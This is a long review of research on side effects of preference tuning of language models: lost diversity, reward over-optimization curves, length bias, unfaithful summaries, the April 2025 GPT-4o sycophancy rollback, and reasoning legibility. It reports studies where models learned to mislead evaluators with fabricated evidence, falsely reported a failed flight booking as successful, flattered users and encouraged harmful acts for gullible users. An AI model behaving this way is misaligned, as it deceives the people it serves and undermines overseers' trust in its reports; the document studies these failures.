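DPO's stories used about 8% fewer different words than the starting model's and scored slightly higher. With DivPO at 30%, the stories were more varied than the starting model's and scored about 2% below DPO's. For the keywords alone, DivPO's diversity was 75% higher than DPO's and its quality 6.4% lower. The loss of variety from ordinary tuning is thus partly avoidable, but beyond some point more variety lowers quality. These quality scores came from a reward model. If it reproduces the annotators' preference for the familiar, it will score some stories lower merely for being unusual, and the true loss of quality may be smaller than measured.

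Researchers have proposed other remedies. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes asking a model for several plausible answers with the likelihood of each. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a base model and a tuned one write the answer jointly. *CreativityNeuro* adjusts a model's weights directly, which cut the share of its output made up of its ten most-used words by about 10 percentage points.

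### When narrower answers are better

For many questions, people want the most reliable answer rather than a variety of answers. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, and that diversity helped only on hard problems with many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, soft preference learning solved 10% more of the hard grade-school problems than DPO, because a model that repeats the same approach fails in the same way each time.

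Disagreement among annotators is also partly noise. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be carelessness or chance. A model that reproduced those proportions would give bad answers about as often as annotators mistakenly chose them. Some sharpening towards the majority filters out such errors, as a vote would. Much of a base model's variety also consists of poor answers, and Fortier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could outperform base models on diversity once the measure also took quality into account.

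These arguments don't excuse poor calibration, since someone who asks a factual question can't tell which answers to trust if the model is equally sure of its right and wrong ones. They also apply to only one user at a time. A person who asks for a story about a doctor may be delighted with it, but can't see that thousands of other people got nearly the same one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Developers collect preference data by asking people which of two answers they prefer, which measures the first effect but misses the second.

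## How side effects grow with the strength of preference tuning

In the ByteDance run described above, the model's test scores rose and then fell, while the variety of its answers dropped throughout. Researchers have to measure quality at many levels of optimization to learn where such a peak lies and what moves it, and human judgments are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

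### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the true measure of an answer's quality. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. These proxies are imperfect copies of the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

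The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, a little at each training step. In both cases, the KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the optimization has gone. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

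The proxy's score went on rising as optimization grew stronger, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The starting model scores zero. The constant a mostly sets how steeply quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Each method has its own values of a and b. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

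### Where quality peaks

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gold score falls back to zero at d = a/b for best-of-n, which is twice the distance to the peak. For reinforcement learning it does so at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve takes these values:

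| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The score stays within about 10% of its best between d = 2 and d = 4, even though the KL divergence quadruples. Tuning past the peak at d = 2.7 makes the model worse, but it remains better than the starting model until d = 7.4, so in Neth's terms there is no actual loss before that point.

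A single before-and-after test can't show which side of the peak a model is on. In this example, the score is 1.0 both at d = 1, where quality is still rising, and at about d = 4.9, where it is falling.

The peak's position depends heavily on b. Halving b to 0.25 moves the peak from 2.7 to about 20. Gao and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, b shrank as the proxy grew, while a hardly changed. A better reward model therefore postpones the fall but doesn't remove it.

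They also tested the usual KL penalty, and it worked like stopping training early. It did not give better answers at a given KL divergence from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

### More data and fresh feedback

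Training a better reward model also takes more comparisons. In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. Logarithmic growth fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, but linear growth fitted badly.

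The theory of Aouad and colleagues also limits how far a developer can safely push preference tuning. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. They tested their scaling law by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, and have not yet tested it by training one.

Another remedy is to collect fresh feedback as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the final score. In the worked example, two rounds would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues,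 who found that retraining the reward model slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains with each round.

### Direct preference methods

DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model whose score the language model could exploit during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same preference pairs with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

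Performance rose and then fell under all three methods. With loose constraints, models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which formula describes it.

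A model's KL divergence from its starting point doesn't alone predict how much its quality falls. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalizing KL divergence. At similar KL divergence, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

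All of these curves track a judge's overall verdict on an answer. A rising verdict can hide a fall in any quality to which the judge gives little weight, so omitted qualities may start to decline before the peak. The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is related. Their gold model can't capture any mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want.

### Answer length

Answer length is an easily measured example of how a reward model can go wrong. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, even when extra words no longer help. They report that in other experiments with the same setup, optimized models did write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

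Rafailov and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues that tracked the length of models' answers during DPO training. The answers kept getting longer throughout, but past a certain point the models' win rate in comparisons stopped rising.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the change in a model's preferences could be explained by answer length alone. Length explained more in small models and in models under tight KL constraints. They suggest that a model with little room to change picks up the simplest pattern in the data first, so gentle tuning may not avoid a bias towards length. Their measure shows how closely preferences followed length, though, not how much longer the answers became.

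Correcting for length during training did not remove the hump. The corrected model won more often when the comparison adjusted for length, but it did worse than the ordinary model under tight constraints and still declined under loose ones. Length is therefore only one of the features that training can exploit.

### Bias, truthfulness, privacy and ethics

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five qualities in four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model before tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the tuning used a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

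| Quality | Average change over the whole process | Where most of the change happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on questions that invite false answers | Fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private details | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | Fell from 56.8% to about 39% | Both steps |
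| Toxic language | Negligible | Small rise, then a small fall |

Supervised fine-tuning does not optimize a preference score, so the changes in stereotyping and accuracy provide little evidence about the effects of stronger preference tuning. Li and colleagues also attribute the small rise in toxicity to supervised fine-tuning, because some of the example answers were toxic. PPO and DPO then lowered toxicity, possibly because the preferred answers were on average less toxic than the rejected ones.

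The leaks fit the argument about omitted qualities better. In that test, a user told the model a private detail, stressed that it was confidential, and then asked for it. Most of the increase in leaks came from PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues think models learn from preference data to comply with the latest request.

The results on stereotypes and ethics may have the same cause. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with statements that were all biased. In the ethics test, it had to say whether actions that were all wrong went against human morality. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would look more biased on the first test and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that tuning made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they apply this explanation only to the stereotype results.

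An earlier round of training can protect a quality that the later objective leaves out. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train agents that work with software tools. The effects of training the agents to avoid harmful actions largely persisted through later training for helpfulness. But across all the training configurations, safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once produced a result on the same line.

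### Faithfulness to a source

A good summary reports what a document claims, even if the claim is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. One version's claim agreed with what models generally believe, and the other's contradicted it. A summary could add a separate, clearly marked warning and still count as faithful. The measure is the share of summaries that were faithful when the claim agreed with models' beliefs, minus the share that were faithful when it contradicted them.

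The team measured this gap in published copies of models from successive training stages. In Tulu-3, an open model, the gap after supervised fine-tuning was 6.3 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 4.2 points for the 70-billion version. After DPO, the gaps were 26.1 and 31.2 points. In OLMo-3, another open model, the gap grew from 5.0 to 11.3 points. After Tulu-3's last stage, outcome-only reinforcement learning, the gap was 23.2 points in the smaller version and 31.4 in the larger.

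DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On safety-related topics, the larger Tulu-3 model faithfully summarized 90.9% of the contradicting documents before DPO and 36.3% after it. The share of summaries that reported the opposite of the source without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Part of this may come from a conflict between objectives. Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. If so, the objective penalized faithfulness directly. But safety data can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate run without it, the gap was 8.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and DPO added another 11.5. A language model judged the summaries, and the study compared training stages rather than longer and shorter runs of DPO.

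### Errors that people miss

Preference tuning may also make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, which ten students could test for up to ten minutes. They trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one built for the task and one based on general chatbot preferences.

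| Setup | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators who made more errors after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

In all three setups, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the tuned models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The tuned question-answering models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. Evaluators spent as much time as before, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

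That reward was unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The language model was given only the opening, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward could favor only arguments that sounded right.

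Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setup with the full story, a newer language model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, although it no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack full information too.

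The human results still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, and they show what can happen when an objective cannot detect correctness. But they are weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning, where the reward model usually receives the material in question. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward involved running each program on two simple tests. However, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

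### Doses tested for each quality

A dose here is a level of optimization at which someone measured the quality. Training stages are a weak substitute for doses because each stage uses a different method and different data.

| Quality | Study | Doses tested | Shape of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, gold model | Gao and colleagues | Many KL distances, two methods | Humped |
| Overall quality, GPT-4 as judge | Rafailov and colleagues | Seven constraints, with checkpoints | Humped, nearly absent for IPO in the largest model |
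| Answer length | Park and colleagues | Several points in DPO training | Monotone rise |
| Faithfulness to a source | Zahraei and colleagues | Two or three stages | Sharp fall at DPO, then partial recovery or none |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Li and colleagues | Three stages | Rise, mostly before preference tuning |
| Truthfulness | Li and colleagues | Three stages | Fall, mostly before preference tuning |
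| Privacy | Li and colleagues | Three stages | Fall, mostly at PPO or DPO |
| Recognizing wrong actions | Li and colleagues | Three stages | Improvement at each stage |
| Avoiding toxic language | Li and colleagues | Three stages | No clear net change |
| Ease of spotting errors | Wen and colleagues | Before and after | Fall, shape unknown |
| Safety of agents' actions | Plaut | Before and after helpfulness training | Largely held |

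Answer length is the only single quality in the table that was measured at rising strengths of tuning. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance also measured entropy this way, and like answer length, it moved in one direction. The two 2026 studies of single qualities compare stages or training configurations, so they can't show whether half as much DPO would have done half the damage.

Researchers could fill this gap with an existing kind of experiment. Rafailov and colleagues already trained models under seven constraints and saved checkpoints during training. Testing a similar set of models for privacy, truthfulness and faithfulness would produce a dose-response curve for each quality, which researchers could compare with the curve for overall quality.

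## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Preference tuning could plausibly encourage sycophancy, since the people whose judgments supply the reward may like being told they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT because it was sycophantic, and published an unusually detailed account of how the model had passed the company's checks.

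### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

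OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

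An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. Under the usual tuning formula with β = 0.1, the odds of the honest answer are multiplied by about 55 in the first case and divided by about 7 in the second, though only the weights differ. The restaurant agent of Cross and colleagues had the same fault, since it could give up customer satisfaction for volume.

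OpenAI checks a new model in four ways before launch. Its safety tests, which can block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no launch test measured it.

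OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update's new reward also came from thumbs ratings. The good results were weaker evidence than they looked because the tests partly measured what the model had been trained to improve, much as engagement figures do for a social feed.

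In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Search and music companies found that measuring for longer exposed annoyances that drove people away, but it would expose flattery only if people eventually tire of it. In its second statement, OpenAI went further, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results were good.

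The rollback is fairly good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it reversed several changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. The claim that the thumbs signal played a role rests on OpenAI's own preliminary analysis. OpenAI also gave no sycophancy score for either version, so the size of the degradation is unknown.

### What human preferences reward

Researchers had suspected for years that training on human feedback contributed to sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

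"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether the training data encouraged sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also preferred more often, other things being equal.

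The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same mixture of tendencies. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. It preferred that answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

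Optimizing harder against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the language model was less likely to adopt users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, it repeated their mistakes more often and slanted its feedback further toward what users said they liked.

Later work weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded answers from three sets of human judgments. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference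 was for agreement with valid claims.

The collections differed most when agreeing with the user was wrong. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like ChatGPT users who rate responses with a thumbs button, so the result fits OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

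Preference tuning may also add little to the sycophancy that models already have. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. One of their three benchmarks gives the model a user's background and opinions, then prompts it to take a side. A score of 50% means the model agrees and disagrees with the user equally often.

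| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across the three benchmarks, preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. OLMo 3's largest rise on this benchmark came in its last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

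These are small models, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may have entered through the supervised training examples, a sizable part of which were written by other companies' preference-tuned models. The results also do not conflict with OpenAI's account, since earlier training can supply the tendency while the reward determines how far it is restrained. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. A reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the one used for Claude 2 did not.

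### Training directly on user feedback

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model's main reward is users' thumbs ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round the model talked to these users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the result.

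Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight and could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognize the gullible users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. This would barely change an average over all users, and scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often did not change.

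Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. In the booking task, using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the trained model from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of booking.

The experiment shows that a small minority of exploitable users can be enough for a model to learn to give bad answers. But its simulated users were designed to reward such answers, so it can't show how often real people would. It also relied on user ratings far more than a product with several reward signals is likely to.

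There is no dose-response curve for the incident, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured one for a different reward. They trained Llama 3.2 with AI judges that rewarded either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, social harmony and empathy, or its opposite. Models trained for the values gave in to unwarranted claims more often than models trained for the opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The effect is small, and after 1,000 steps the models trained for the values gave in only 2 points more often than one trained with a neutral judge. The researchers had also picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

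### What sycophantic answers do to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

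Two randomized experiments tested the effects of sycophancy. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people would blame the user, followed by an answer that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The sycophantic AI in that experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

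People who got sycophantic answers rated the user, or themselves, as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. Even so, they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants stated their intentions right after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

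Part of the gap may come from the comparison answers, since being told they are wrong also affects people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used different standing instructions to vary how strongly GPT-5.4-mini flattered users. They measured how often it agreed with users' stated views on one benchmark, and how accurate it was on another after a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong or alternative answer.

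| Instructions | Agreed with the user's views | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None (the default) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate, even against the facts | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then randomly assigned people to one of these versions or to a mildly sycophantic one. In one study, 200 people debated policy questions with the AI, and in another, 198 people got its feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accurate version, which agreed with them much less than the default did, as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. The flattering versions scored no better than the default. A company that reduced sycophancy in this way could expect the change to do worse in an A/B test.

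There was less evidence of harm to judgment in these studies than in Cheng and colleagues' work. The chatbot version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, although the accurate version was more likely than the default to leave people less confident. With about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed modest effects. The tasks also differed, since debating plastic bags is unlike being told that one treated a friend well.

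### Sycophancy in 2026 models

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025 and published no score for the withdrawn version, so there is no baseline for measuring recovery, and later models can only be compared with each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o itself. The share of sycophantic answers ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The researchers work at Meta, which competes with the other developers, but they checked their automatic grader against human labels and found agreement on about 92% of items.

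Near-zero rates show that a developer can largely remove this behavior, at least on this test, and the highest rates show that others have not. A single instruction to put accuracy first raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under pressure by 22 points, so the model could resist pressure much better than it did by default.

Most published figures for newer models come from developers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that Anthropic's automated audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and Opus 5 at 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Both scores are close to the minimum, but Anthropic produced them itself, and the review gives no margins of error.

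The rate of flattery also varies between users, which an average hides. Across the 14 models, users who signaled that they did not want to hear disagreement got undeserved agreement 34.2% of the time, against 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so the increase in everyday use may be smaller. In May 2025 OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

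## Reasoning models rewarded only for the final answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers often train this ability with outcome-only reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct result. People also want to be able to read the reasoning, want the answer to depend on it, and want the model to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer, but the reward doesn't measure any of these qualities.

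*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents the method in detail. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model and learned from rewards alone. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each response in proportion to

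(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 of them are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets a push of +1.7 and each wrong one a push of −0.6. The push applies to the whole response, so sound and muddled working get the same push if both end in the right number.

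R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer and were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to prevent this. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how far it moved in total.

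### Readable reasoning

DeepSeek began training R1, the model it released, with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. A 1,000-word English chain containing 50 Chinese words would earn 0.95. The added reward made the model perform slightly worse. It also checks only the language of the words, so a chain entirely in English could score 1 and still be impossible to follow.

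Skipped steps in a chain of thought are harder to count than foreign words. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used small language models as readers. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models working on competition math, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each chain at successive points, gave a small model the text before each cut and recorded whether it could finish the problem correctly. A chain scores well if the small model can do this from an early cut.

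The most accurate of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th for usefulness to the small models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, which barely changed when they controlled for chain length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which was equally accurate, ranked third for usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

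Small models were better at judging whether a chain of thought on a math problem was right when it came from a model that ranked high on usefulness to weak readers. On the math problems that most models failed, the small models' score for catching errors without false alarms was 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's chains and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's, where 1 is perfect. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after a correction for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

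None of this shows that outcome-only training made reasoning less readable. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, with different training data, and had no copies from before the reinforcement learning. They found that the reasoning of some accurate models was less useful to small language models, which may have trouble in different places than people do. Adding an ordinary reward model to the training would probably not help, because the scores three such models gave to chains of thought were almost unrelated to how useful the chains were.

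### Reasoning that the answer depends on

A chain of thought can be clear and complete without affecting the model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduces one measure of whether a model uses its reasoning and another of whether an outsider could use it to reach an answer.

Causal importance is the first. The researchers cut the chain after each token, force the model to answer on the spot, and note the probability it gives to the answer it reaches with the full chain. They then compare each of these probabilities with the final one:

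causal importance = average over all cut points k of JS(probability at k, final probability)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. The examples below assume that the model ends up giving its answer a probability of 0.9.

| Probability of that answer during the reasoning | Causal importance |
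|---|---|
| 0.85 from the start | 0.003 |
| 0.25 for the first half, then 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 for the first nine-tenths, then 0.9 | 0.21 |

In the top row, the model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything, so the chain had no effect on it. The table also shows that a score can't be read as a percentage, because a model that settles on its answer about two-fifths of the way through a useful chain would score only 0.1.

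The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain and ask a strong model, GPT-4o-mini, to solve the problem twice, once from the question and the chain and once from the chain alone. If the two answers match, the chain scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because the strong model can fill in missing steps, so a low score means that even a capable reader couldn't work out the answer from the text.

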